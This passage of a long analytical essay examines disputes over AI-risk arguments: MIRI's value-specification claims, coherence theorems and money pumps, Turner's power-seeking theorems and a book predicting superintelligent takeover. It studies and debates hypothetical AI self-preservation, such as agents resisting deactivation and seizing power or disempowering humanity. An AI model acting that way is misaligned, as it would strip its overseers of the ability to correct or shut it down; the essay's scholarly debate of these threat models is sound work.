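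Soares used the cauldron story again in a 2017 talk and called it "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. He said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in making sure that the part of the system that picks actions was correctly connected to the result of that process. Barnett reasonably cites this as evidence that Soares thought both specifying values and getting an AI to care about them were hard.

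| Text | Understanding | Specifying | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2007 essay | Doesn't claim an AI will lack it | Hard to do by hand | Necessary for safety; difficulty not discussed |
| Bensinger's 2013 essay | A superintelligence will have it, but its seed won't | Hard | Fails because the specification is wrong |
| Yudkowsky's 2016 talk | The AI that produces smiles has it | Hard even for small tasks | Keeping an AI's goals stable is a separate problem |
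| Soares's 2017 talk | Doesn't claim an AI will lack it | Important work | A separate, important task |

Other texts show the same pattern. An early paper on MIRI's website, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, assumes that a future AI will have a utility function. An entry on Arbital, a reference site that hosted many explanations of MIRI's ideas, says that making an AI nice is hard because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". This almost directly states the claim Barnett attributed to MIRI.

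The 2017 version of MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, complicates his argument because it calls writing out people's full intentions "implausible if not impossible" but then says that a machine might learn them. Similarly, nobody can write a rule that identifies cats in pictures, but a system can learn to recognise them from examples. *What is ambitious value learning?* also distinguishes between writing a specification by hand and finding one in data. GPT-4 is evidence that extracting values from data is easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested, though they had never said that it was impossible. It doesn't show that people can write their values down by hand, since nobody wrote its values function that way.

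### The replies

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people would approve of. He distinguished getting something into an AI's predictions from getting it into its preferences, and said that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need good bearings but is impossible to build for other reasons.

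In a 2024 comment on his old essay, Yudkowsky described its point as a measurement. He thought it might take a few tens of thousands of bits to describe what people want, and used 13,333 bits as an example. All of that information, he said, has to get into the AI's preferences somehow. He added that he had not claimed in the essay that this would be hard, and that nothing in it ruled out people doing it by typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

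Barnett replied that complexity would matter much less if developers already had a function that scored outcomes. If telling an AI to "maximise whatever this model rates highly" took 100 bits, they would no longer need to get the other 13,233 bits into its preferences separately. Carlsmith's estimate that picking out an existing concept takes at most 14 bits relies on the same idea.

Another participant objected with a comparison to growing meat in a laboratory. A scientist may know exactly which 500 gene variants a cell needs, and be able to print the list with a short computer command, but she still needs a way to change the cell's genes. Similarly, a short pointer to human values helps only if developers know how to make an AI pursue what it points to. This is a good objection to the idea that a value function would solve alignment, but Barnett claimed only that it would solve one part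 of the problem, as the list of variants solves part of the scientist's.

Bensinger asked why consulting an AI about what people value should be better than consulting a person, which was already possible. An AI can answer far more questions far faster, and developers can run it inside another system. But if a person's judgement isn't good enough to guide a superintelligence, the same judgement may not be good enough when an AI provides it faster.

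Soares said he had predicted, in late 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. He worried instead about a powerful system optimizing as hard as it could for GPT-4's idea of "moral". An evaluator that works well on ordinary choices can fail badly under that much optimization. Suppose it mistakenly rates one bad plan in a thousand as excellent. Someone who shows it ten bad plans has about a 1 percent chance of seeing any of them rated excellent. A system that searches a million plans, of which ten are excellent, will find about 1,000 bad ones with the same rating. If it picks one of the top-rated plans at random, it will pick a bad one about 99 percent of the time.

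Barnett thought demanding much better judgement than a human's was unreasonable and inconsistent with the 2007 essay. The essay partly supports him, because Yudkowsky writes about describing "all the judgments you would make", which are an ordinary person's judgements. But the essay's imagined device, the Outcome Pump, has a Regret Button, and it avoids futures in which the user presses it. The device can therefore use an ordinary person's verdict, yet it still fails, because a burning beam kills the user before he can reach the button.

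Soares was clarifying the argument when he said that a value function must withstand a powerful search for high scores. The 2007 story and the 2016 fable about smiles both include systems that get good scores in ways their makers would hate. GPT-4 has an advantage over the button because it can judge a plan before anyone carries it out, but its good answers to everyday ethical questions don't show that it would pass this harder test. Barnett later asked Yudkowsky how capable an AI would have to be before these failures began. That question is related to the charge by Barnett and colleagues that the theory fits any evidence.

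### Who misread whom

Barnett complained that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had answered him as if his argument were about whether superintelligences would understand humans. His complaint against Yudkowsky is justified. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who thought they had shown that he expected superintelligences to struggle to understand humans had "arrived at a contradiction". Barnett had already stated twice in his post that he wasn't claiming this, and he quoted both statements in his answer. The rest of Yudkowsky's reply was more relevant, because it distinguished predictions from preferences, and that distinction helps to decide how much GPT-4's answers matter.

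Soares did more to find out what Barnett meant. He wrote out several possible versions of the argument, noticed that one was just the understanding claim again, and answered the version Barnett seemed most likely to mean. Bensinger first asked whether understanding something didn't more or less imply being able to recognise it in practice. After Barnett explained that he meant a function people could consult, Bensinger thanked him for a "helpful clarification" and said he now saw why Barnett thought the difference mattered. But he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem.

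That last statement is hard to reconcile with the early texts. Another Arbital entry, which Barnett quotes, describes the central problem of value identification as finding a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value". It adds that this would probably solve that whole problem. In 2017, Soares also called learning values critical work. Bensinger's statement is easier to defend if he meant only a function as good as an ordinary person's judgement, since the function described in the Arbital entry would have to be much better.

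The misreading was partly Barnett's fault. He used GPT-4's common sense as evidence about specifying human values, although it is also the obvious evidence about whether an AI understands them. One participant thought his position almost contradictory until realizing that Barnett meant a function that people could use from outside the AI. A year later, Barnett wrote that he had been "too careless" with his language and that readers had misinterpreted him in a predictable way.

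MIRI's researchers also complained that Barnett had misread *them*. On the specifying claim, the texts mostly support his reading. But he read too much into a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky praised the remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett said this gave some support to the idea that Yudkowsky had considered late understanding a major part of the alignment problem. The original exchange was about how soon powerful AI would follow once machines understood language, so it is evidence of what Yudkowsky expected to happen but says little about what he thought made alignment difficult.

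Everyone involved in this exchange agreed that a superintelligence would understand people, so repeating that point couldn't settle much. Bensinger's 2013 argument depends on the seed AI being unable to understand its instructions while programmers can still correct it. GPT-4 understood such instructions without being powerful enough to take over, and Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good at language so early. Developers can at least try to use that understanding to set a system's goals, which the 2013 essay assumed they couldn't do.

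MIRI's later position goes beyond these early texts in two ways. The first is that it compares the difficulty of the two problems. Soares recalled estimating that aiming a powerful AI at any chosen target was at least 80 percent of the difficulty, and thought he had probably said so publicly. But in the 2017 talk he named both tasks without ranking them. He may well have held the later view at the time, but a critic relying on the talk could not have known that.

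The reason for expecting an AI not to care about human values also changed. In the 2013 essay, programmers can give the AI a goal but choose a bad one, whereas in the later argument they don't know how to give a trained network any particular goal. Looking back, Bensinger was puzzled by his essay's assumption that people could give an AI a utility function they had written. The conclusion is the same, but an important premise is different. If changing a premise makes an argument new, this one is new, although MIRI's agenda had already said that developers would have to work out the intended goals and also find a way to build an AI that pursues them.

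### Why a parable allows several readings

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note above the 2007 essay, saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to find human values hard to understand or predict. He explained that the essay was about the "algorithmic complexity of human values", roughly the length of the shortest program that could reproduce people's judgements. This complexity affects how much an AI's goals must include but, according to Yudkowsky, has no bearing on what an AI can know.

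The explanation is a clarification, because the original essay says that a finite message could describe all of a person's judgements but would not be small. One of the note's supporting arguments is weak. Yudkowsky says that if the essay had been about what AIs can't do, its main example would have been an AI. But parables often use one thing to stand for another, and the essay itself compares patching a wish with programming a computer to do arithmetic one sum at a time.

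Readers of a parable have to infer which details are premises. The Outcome Pump can't accept instructions in English, and a reader in 2007 might have thought this caused the trouble. A defender can cite the same sentence and answer that this detail is incidental, because a pump that could hold a conversation would still need the right goal. If the argument had been written with numbered premises, the author would have had to decide whether the pump's inability to understand English was one of them.

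Even Yudkowsky described the essay's point differently at different times. Early in 2024, he said it was about how much information an AI's preferences need. Later that year, he told Barnett that it illustrated why "crisp physical predicates" (exact physical conditions, such as distance from a building) can't express what people want. The two descriptions are compatible, since a short list of physical conditions can't describe something long and complicated. But the later one is very close to the specifying claim and hard to reconcile with the suggestion that the essay didn't address difficulty at all.

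Other people also use stories like the Outcome Pump to warn about bad specifications. Van Roy (2025) begins *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, with King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold and loses his food and his daughter. Van Roy uses the story to explain what happens when a system follows an inaccurate specification of someone's preferences. Readers who took the Outcome Pump as such a warning were therefore reading it in an ordinary way.

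A reviewer of Barnett's post went further and insisted on reading the essay as a story about AI and genies, regardless of what Yudkowsky now said about it. That reading can't establish what Yudkowsky believed, though it is a reasonable way to enjoy a story. It is fairer to hold him to the conclusions he states outright, such as that no wish smaller than a whole morality is safe. A critic can add that many readers drew a further lesson, as long as she attributes it to them.

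### What someone who revises an argument owes to earlier critics

Permanently revising a bad argument is legitimate, and it is not a motte-and-bailey. But a revision can be unfair to people who criticised the earlier version if the author presents it as what he always meant, because their accurate objections then look like misreadings. Aikin and Casey warned that steelmanning can do the same harm.

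The author should therefore say what changed and when, leave the old text available, and acknowledge any valid objections to it. He should also say whether the change affects his confidence in the conclusion.

Yudkowsky's note meets some of these standards. He signed and dated it, put it above the essay and described the reading he rejected. Barnett's own post describes people who held that reading, so Yudkowsky did not invent it. But Barnett couldn't tell whether the note was about him. Yudkowsky could have prevented this by adding that some critics accepted that a superintelligence would understand human values and objected only to what MIRI had said about specifying them.

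Bensinger was more open about what had changed. He said which parts of his 2013 essay now seemed wrong to him, called MIRI's use of "value specification" needlessly confusing, and admitted that progress in language had surprised him. He still thought none of this made alignment look much easier. Critics could dispute that without arguing over whether anything had changed.

Barnett has similar obligations because he changed his post too. It now says that GPT-4 "literally executes your intended instructions in practice". When Bensinger quoted the passage in his reply, it lacked those words and mentioned only asking GPT-4 to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett told Bensinger in the discussion that he had added clarifications, but the passage doesn't show which words are new. The addition matters because doing what people intend is different from judging outcomes correctly when asked.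 Someone reading the post today could easily think Bensinger ignored a point that wasn't there when he replied.

Barnett handled his later restatement better. In his review a year afterwards, he mainly argued that language models usually do what users mean and don't pursue a flawed goal to extremes. He said this was "not identical to the content of this post", so readers can see that Bensinger's 2023 reply addressed a different argument.

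## When the argument rests on a theorem

A theorem, unlike a parable, should make its premises clear, because proving it requires stating every condition it needs. If an argument for AI risk rests on a theorem, critics and defenders should be able to look up the proven result and agree on which version they are discussing.

### The money pump

An agent maximises expected utility if it acts as though it had given every outcome a score and always chose the option with the highest average score, weighted by probability. According to coherence arguments, capable AI systems will act this way because an agent that doesn't will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

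The usual illustration is a money pump. An agent has vanilla ice cream and $1.00. It prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and it will pay a cent to swap its ice cream for a flavour it prefers. It pays for strawberry, then chocolate, then vanilla, and now has the ice cream it started with and 97 cents. After 33 rounds it has the same ice cream and one cent. No set of scores fits these preferences, since each flavour would have to score higher than itself.

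Coherence arguments start from the claim that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be liable to pursue dominated strategies. People who make these arguments usually add that an agent maximising expected utility will probably pursue goals, seek power and resist shutdown. Many of them have also written that theorems guarantee the first claim. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, looked up the theorems they cite and found none that states it.

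| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions | No mention of dominated strategies |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other sets of conditions | No mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break certain rules | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
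| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | No mention of preferences or dominated strategies |
| Complete class | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Completeness is the condition that matters most here. It requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if it is raised to $11. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when $1 is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No single utility function fits it, because the egg and the egg plus $1 would both need the same score as the album.

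A money pump for such an agent starts with the egg plus $1. The agent has no preference between that and the album, so it may trade for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may then trade the album for the egg, and it has lost $1. Thornley's agent avoids this by remembering what it gave up. Once it has turned down the egg plus $1, it won't choose anything it likes less than that, so it keeps the album. This rule never forces it to act against a preference.

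A 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for all four of Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. But those arguments need further assumptions that an agent with a memory like this may violate, and the arguments for the three conditions other than completeness assume completeness.

### Replies that offered a theorem

Yudkowsky replied under the post that he would supply the missing theorem. He would use the ice cream pump to establish transitivity, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He would establish completeness by swapping any two goods the agent couldn't compare, in whichever direction completed a pump, since the agent would have no reason to object. He would then use the complete class theorem to finish the argument.

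Thornley answered that the ice cream money pump rules out only preferences that form a loop. An agent could prefer A to B and B to C, and have a preferential gap between A and C, without having a loop. An agent that remembers what it turned down would refuse the swap that completes a money pump.

Other readers tried to repair the first step. In one attempt, an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is exactly indifferent between A and C. It starts with C, pays $1 for B, pays $1 for A, and then trades A for C plus $1, so it ends up with C again and has lost $1. Thornley accepted this but pointed out that it doesn't work if there is a gap between A and C. Another reader then proposed letting an agent with that gap choose between A and C. If it picked C, it would pay a cent for B and another for A, ending up two cents worse off than if it had picked A. Thornley replied that an agent that foresaw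 these trades would pick A. He added that he had become less sure that advanced AI systems would know their trades in advance, so there might be reason to expect transitive preferences after all.

Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of an agent that was incoherent but not dominated, and objected that passing up free money counts as being dominated too. That objection rules out some ways of avoiding the money pump. For example, an agent that holds the egg and trades only for things it strictly prefers will refuse the album, so it can't make a second trade that swaps the album for the egg plus $1.

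An agent that knows all the trades in advance can avoid both mistakes. If its strict preferences contain no loops, any finite set of possible outcomes includes at least one to which it prefers no other. It can plan for that outcome and keep to the plan, and it won't turn down anything it likes better along the way. So the claim Thornley attacked is false when outcomes are certain and the agent knows which trades are coming. When the agent doesn't know which trades are coming, complete preferences don't protect it either. It might turn down $10 because it expects an offer of $11, and then get only $9.

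### Replies that weakened the claim or defended the wording

One commenter defended a claim weaker than a theorem, suggesting that expected-utility maximisers might be a simple and natural kind of agent, so developers searching for the most powerful agent would probably end up with something close to one. In another comment on the post, they wrote that the theorems and money pumps "strongly hint, but do not prove" that the interesting agents are expected-utility maximisers. Thornley thought the suggestion about the most powerful agent could well be right. He mainly wanted to refute the idea that a powerful agent that didn't start out as an expected-utility maximiser would probably turn itself into one to avoid exploitation.

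Another reply was that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour, and that an agent which sticks to its past choices will eventually look as if it had complete preferences. Thornley answered that defenders still have to specify what the preferences are about. The ice cream agent is wasting its money if it cares about flavours, but may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades. A defender who allows preferences to be about anything can describe any behaviour as maximising utility, but then can't use that description to predict what an agent will do.

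Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, thought the critic was being too literal. He called the title "straightforwardly wrong" because the cited results are theorems and concern coherence. He compared it to claiming that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of the known theorems don't always hold. He also called the target a straw man, since hardly anyone believed that every advanced AI would fit a utility function perfectly.

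Thornley apologised for being unclear and said he was attacking a weaker claim, that any agent whose preferences don't fit expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least some situation. He had defined his terms in the post's second sentence, and his appendix shows that people did make this claim. Steve Omohundro had written that a system's preferences always fit expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities". Even Rohin Shah, in a post arguing that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour, wrote that anyone who deviates from the theory "must be executing a dominated strategy". So the target wasn't a straw man, but Habryka was right about the title, because a reader who saw only the title would think Thornley denied that Von Neumann and Morgenstern had proved anything.

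Another commenter preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, under which a coherence theorem shows that you have some coherence property if you aren't "shooting yourself in the foot" in some sense. Thornley replied that however defenders specified that sense and that property, either nobody had proved the result or it couldn't support the conclusion about AI. This answers the replies about wording, since a looser definition changes what counts as a coherence theorem but doesn't supply the one the argument needs. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page lists a later post by John Wentworth and David Lorell with a more modest title, "A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem".

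### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alex Turner, who later wrote the memo criticising counting arguments, worked on a different theorem. It concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as power, are useful for almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which a leading machine-learning conference published in 2021, imagine an agent moving between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state *s* as

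POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. E averages over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state has power 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has power 2/3, because the higher of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

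The word "tend" in the title also has an exact meaning. Suppose an agent could end up shut down, in room 1 or in room 2, and these outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six possible assignments and a room gets it in the other four, so most assignments favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any starting rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour avoiding a given final state as favour ending up in it. With thousands of alternatives, as in the video game Pac-Man, the overwhelming majority of rearrangements favour avoiding immediate death.

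The results depend on several conditions:

- The agent can see its whole situation and follows an optimal policy.
- The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward over the long run.
- The options on one side must include a relabelled copy of the options on the other.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

Even under these conditions, the option with more power is not always the best choice. In one of the paper's examples, a longer route gives access to three final states, and a shortcut reaches two of them sooner. The longer route leads to more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but it is the best choice only when the third state has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time.

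Turner and colleagues write that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, and that they don't yet understand when power-seeking in their sense disempowers others. They add that designers try to choose good rewards, so some rearrangements may be more likely than others. But they say that agents like those they model would generally stop people from deactivating them if given the chance, and they conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

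### How people used the result, and what Turner said about it

People citing the paper often leave out these conditions. One speaker on AI risk summarised the formal work as showing that, for a large class of objectives, a system has strong reason to reach states with many more options. A forum commenter objected that probably very few people understood the main theorems or knew which environments they covered.

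Early on, in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner withdrew an informal summary of his results because one of the relationships he had proved was "a bit tautological", and he softened an earlier post. He still thought there was a good chance that someone could prove the general claim.

He and Prasad Tadepalli then dropped the assumption that agents behave optimally in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), pointing out that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. Their theorem covers any retargetable decision-maker, which roughly means one that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing its settings. Turner later called optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment and said that the 2022 paper, unlike the first, had a chance of applying to realistic agents. But the newer theorem still counts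 settings, as formal versions of the counting argument do, and doesn't show which settings training will produce.

### Thorstad's critique

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: power may help an agent achieve its goals, the agent may therefore pursue power, and it may pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and he thinks a theorem about avoiding shutdown establishes something else.

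He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland contained 98 states in which the agent could count sheep, and two rooms remained outside it, 98 percent of rearrangements would favour going to Dreamland. If agents would go there, engineers could easily make them harmless. But if agents would see that Dreamland is just shutdown under another description, counting states is a poor way to predict what they will do.

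The second half of this dilemma is stronger. A real AI system that kept running would have far more than two possible futures, and Dreamland would have to outnumber them all. But the number of states depends on how someone describes the situation, just as the answer to Bertrand's question about a random chord depends on how one draws the chord.

Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about how a particular agent will behave by rearranging its values. For example, he would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do creates many more rearrangements in which he harms her, but doesn't make him more likely to harm her. He expects a superintelligent system with reasonable training to be similar.

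This shows that we can't predict an agent's values from the theorem without knowing how the agent acquired them, but it leaves open whether training will produce good values. Thorstad argues that it might, partly because GPT-4o refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is evidence that the model understands what people value, but not that it cares about those things itself.

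Thorstad has also revised his case. Thorstad (2024) raised five objections in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, including that the theorems treat AI systems as clever enough to overthrow humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. The 2026 paper has three objections, only two of which have the same names as before. He now concentrates on the 2021 theorem and says his remarks should apply to many of its successors. A defender could fairly ask him to address the 2022 result separately, since Turner prefers it. However, the objection about rearranged values seems to apply to both.

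### Whether the informal arguments needed the theorems

With the help of Thornley's and Thorstad's work, a reader can confirm from the texts in an afternoon what each theorem proves, but the texts don't establish whether anyone's case for AI risk depended on it.

Erhardt assumes that AI systems will have utility functions, but needs a reason other than the theorems to expect this, because a capable agent with preferential gaps wouldn't have a utility function. Such an agent can still have goals in Bensinger's loose sense, so Bensinger can accept everything Thornley says about the theorems. The difference between having goals and having a utility function matters in practice, because Thornley later proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they wouldn't resist shutdown.

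Yudkowsky's position is harder to test. He told Ngo in 2021 that people who looked up a theorem and objected to its conditions were missing the deeper idea, which they might grasp by working out for themselves how to pump money from various agents. If that is his reason, refuting the literal claim about theorems needn't change his mind much. But then he is asking others to trust an intuition, which gives them less reason to agree than a proof would.

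The informal argument that AI systems would seek power is older than Turner's theorems and doesn't depend on them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, builds a separate formal framework and concludes that the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals has some truth but may not help much with prediction. An argument from the 2021 theorem to a coming catastrophe also has to assume that real systems resemble the modelled agents, that training doesn't strongly favour the harmless arrangements of rewards, and that the systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. Critics can accept the theorem and dispute any of these assumptions.

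## Treating one book as the official version of the argument

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gave critics a single text to answer. Before that, Yudkowsky's thoughts on AI were scattered across blog posts totaling 1.2 to 1.4 million words, according to *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*. The reviewer wanted a simple, clear statement of the case and mostly found it in the book.

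The title leaves out two conditions. The full thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes, is that everyone on Earth will die if any company or group builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI. A superintelligence is an AI that is smarter than people at everything. The main argument, shortened, has five steps:

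1. Developers grow AI systems by training them instead of writing their goals by hand, and don't understand in detail what they have grown.
2. The preferences that training produces will therefore be complicated, hard to predict and very unlikely to match human ones.
3. Keeping people alive is not the most efficient way to satisfy such preferences, so a superintelligence would not do it, and it would be powerful enough to defeat anyone who resisted.
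4. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods then have to work at the first attempt on a system that is strong enough.
5. Alignment research is nowhere near good enough for that.

The middle part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world. The last part calls for governments to stop the race to superintelligence, partly by monitoring anyone who owns more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. The book also links to a long online supplement with answers to further questions.

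Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, separates the title thesis from two others in the book. One is that people may well build superintelligence with something like modern methods. The other is that the world should take dramatic action to stop until it has better methods. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the title thesis as an easy call, but they don't say the same about whether anyone will build superintelligence soon.

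Readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have summarised its argument differently. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reduced it to three premises: superintelligence will inevitably come, it will inevitably seek to eliminate all humans, and people can stop it only by not building it. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligence could come soon. He argued that if developers build it with current techniques, it will effectively maximise some goal in ways that are unlikely to leave humans alive, and by then it will be too late to stop it.

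The wording mattered to Marcus's criticism. He objected that existing AI systems have shown no malice, but the argument requires only indifference, since people often destroy things that are in their way without hating them. His other objection, that humans might win a fight against a superintelligence, does address the book, because its thesis is that everyone dies.

Mowshowitz's version isn't quite what other defenders say either. Bensinger describes a superintelligence's goals as an "enormous mess of partly-conflicting drives", which is not obviously the same as maximising a goal. Thornley's objection to assuming a utility function might therefore apply only to Mowshowitz's wording. A reader of Mowshowitz's post noticed how often he listed things the argument didn't rely on, and asked for the minimal set of things it does rely on. Chalmers had asked for much the same thing in 2023.

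### MacAskill's review and Bensinger's reply

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, posted a critical review on X. He objected that evolution was not directed at producing creatures that would keep maximising their descendants in unfamiliar environments, whereas AI developers can train and test for the equivalent. He also thought the book skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use one generation of AI to help align the next, then use both to align the one after.

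MacAskill also distinguished imperfect alignment from catastrophic misalignment. An AI that wants only paperclips, but prefers a guaranteed 100 to an even chance of 0 or 200, might accept a salary from humans rather than gamble on a takeover that could get it shut down. He thought the proposed ban was extremely unlikely to happen, could do harm if governments implemented it badly, and distracted from other work.

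In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bensinger (2025) answered that MacAskill was one of several people who had long misunderstood MIRI's arguments and, unlike new readers, had read their misconceptions into the book. He said the evolution analogy was not the main support for the book's case, and cited pages on how evolution differs from machine learning. He also quoted the online supplement at length.

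Bensinger restated the case without the evolution analogy to show that it wasn't needed. He argued that training for success tends to produce a mind with many internal forces that happen to balance in a way that produces success in training, and that today's systems show signs of such conflicting drives. He added that companies patch the symptoms without finding the causes, so a restriction that works in English can fail when a user switches to Portuguese.

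MacAskill's point about evolution doesn't refute this separate argument. But he was entitled to criticise the analogy, because it fills a good deal of the book. Harms himself granted that the authors hadn't exhaustively explored, at least in the main text, whether the differences between evolution and training matter. MacAskill also had other objections, so he didn't make Ruth's mistake of dismissing a whole case because one comparison failed.

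MacAskill's objection about gradual progress is more important. Bensinger replied that the book doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability. He imagined a ruler who thinks a general can never stage a coup because the general receives only one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but a coup still becomes possible one day, and the general's good behaviour before then is a poor guide to what he will do afterwards. Bensinger also expected people and weaker AIs to make basically no progress on alignment during a race, because an AI too weak to notice that its goals differ from ours is probably too weak to do the research. MacAskill expects such AIs to help a great deal. The two men understand each other here, but disagree about whether step 5 will still be true when someone builds a superintelligence.

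MacAskill's scenario also shows how much the thesis depends on its conditions. If AI helpers invented far better alignment methods, a superintelligence built with them might not count as using anything "remotely like" current techniques. The thesis could then be true even though nobody died. Harms didn't think defenders should rely on this. He wrote in his exchange with the reviewer Clara Collier that what matters is whether future alignment skill will be good enough.

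The exchange did improve the criticism on one point. Bensinger complained of a common straw man that MIRI thinks today's alignment research is irrelevant to superintelligence, when MIRI actually thinks it is insufficient. MacAskill accepted the distinction and asked how anyone could be so confident that the research would be insufficient, even with extra time and help from near-human AIs. Justifying the book's confidence requires an answer to that question, and MacAskill didn't think Bensinger had given one.

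MacAskill also said the book had disappointed him because he had seen it as the authors' chance to give "the strongest version of their arguments". Even allowing for simplification, he found the arguments worse than he had expected.

### How Bensinger misread MacAskill

Bensinger had meanwhile misdescribed MacAskill. He wrote that MacAskill was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen", and that MacAskill thought it was a bad idea for governments to monitor computing power. Habryka objected that Bensinger relied too heavily on one paragraph, in which MacAskill had quoted the book's demand that it become illegal for AI companies to "charge ahead" as they have been doing, and had dismissed "the positive proposal". Read literally, MacAskill's dismissal rules out almost any limit on the AI race, but Habryka thought he had meant to reject only an immediate, crude, worldwide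 ban.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, called Bensinger's description "a ridiculous straw man" and pointed out that the review called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger said the line hadn't stood out to him, and that someone might politely use those words about a risk of 1 in 10,000. He also admitted that he still partly thought of MacAskill as mostly unconcerned about near-term catastrophes, as MacAskill had been earlier.

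So Bensinger had interpreted a new text based on an old impression of its author, which is what he accused MacAskill of doing. MacAskill thought even the old impression was wrong, since he had named preventing such catastrophes as a top cause in an early book. Harms had read a draft of Bensinger's reply and noticed that it didn't match the review. He warned Bensinger that readers might see a straw man, but didn't press the point because he assumed Bensinger knew MacAskill's views from elsewhere.

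Shlegeris suggested a more general reason for such mistakes. He thought that when someone says things will probably be fine because of some feature of the world, people at MIRI often hear a plan that guarantees things will be fine. Bensinger's reading of MacAskill's remarks about using AI to align AI fits this pattern. MacAskill was pointing to a gap in the book's argument, and Bensinger took him to be proposing a race.

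MacAskill then clarified his position, putting the risk of an AI takeover at between 1 and 10 percent, depending on the definition. He favoured many partial measures, including ways to slow AI development once AI starts to accelerate it, and he didn't oppose monitoring computing power. He conceded that he had worded one sentence poorly, and had some sympathy with the complaint that his review hadn't conveyed how alarming he found the situation. Bensinger's reading had some basis, because MacAskill also said he leaned towards thinking that a faster pace *at the moment* was mildly good, partly because society would recognise the problem earlier.

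Bensinger acknowledged that he had been overconfident and added notes at the top of his post. He said he should have presented MacAskill with dilemmas and asked which side he accepted, instead of guessing his view and attacking the guess. He still called the review cagey and thought most readers would interpret it as he had. Shlegeris disagreed and said that Claude's reading of Bensinger's summary was similar to his own.

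Bensinger also complained, with some justification, that people were less interested in straw men of MIRI. Even Habryka, explaining what he thought MacAskill meant, described the book's policy as banning anyone from having more than eight advanced chips. The book gives eight as a possible threshold for international monitoring. At about $30,000 each in 2025, eight chips would cost around $240,000, so the rule would not affect someone with an ordinary home computer.

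### Collier's review and a corrected objection

Other critics thought the book was a poor guide to its authors' case. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier called the book "significantly less coherent" than its authors' earlier writing. She advised anyone who wanted "the real argument" to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead.

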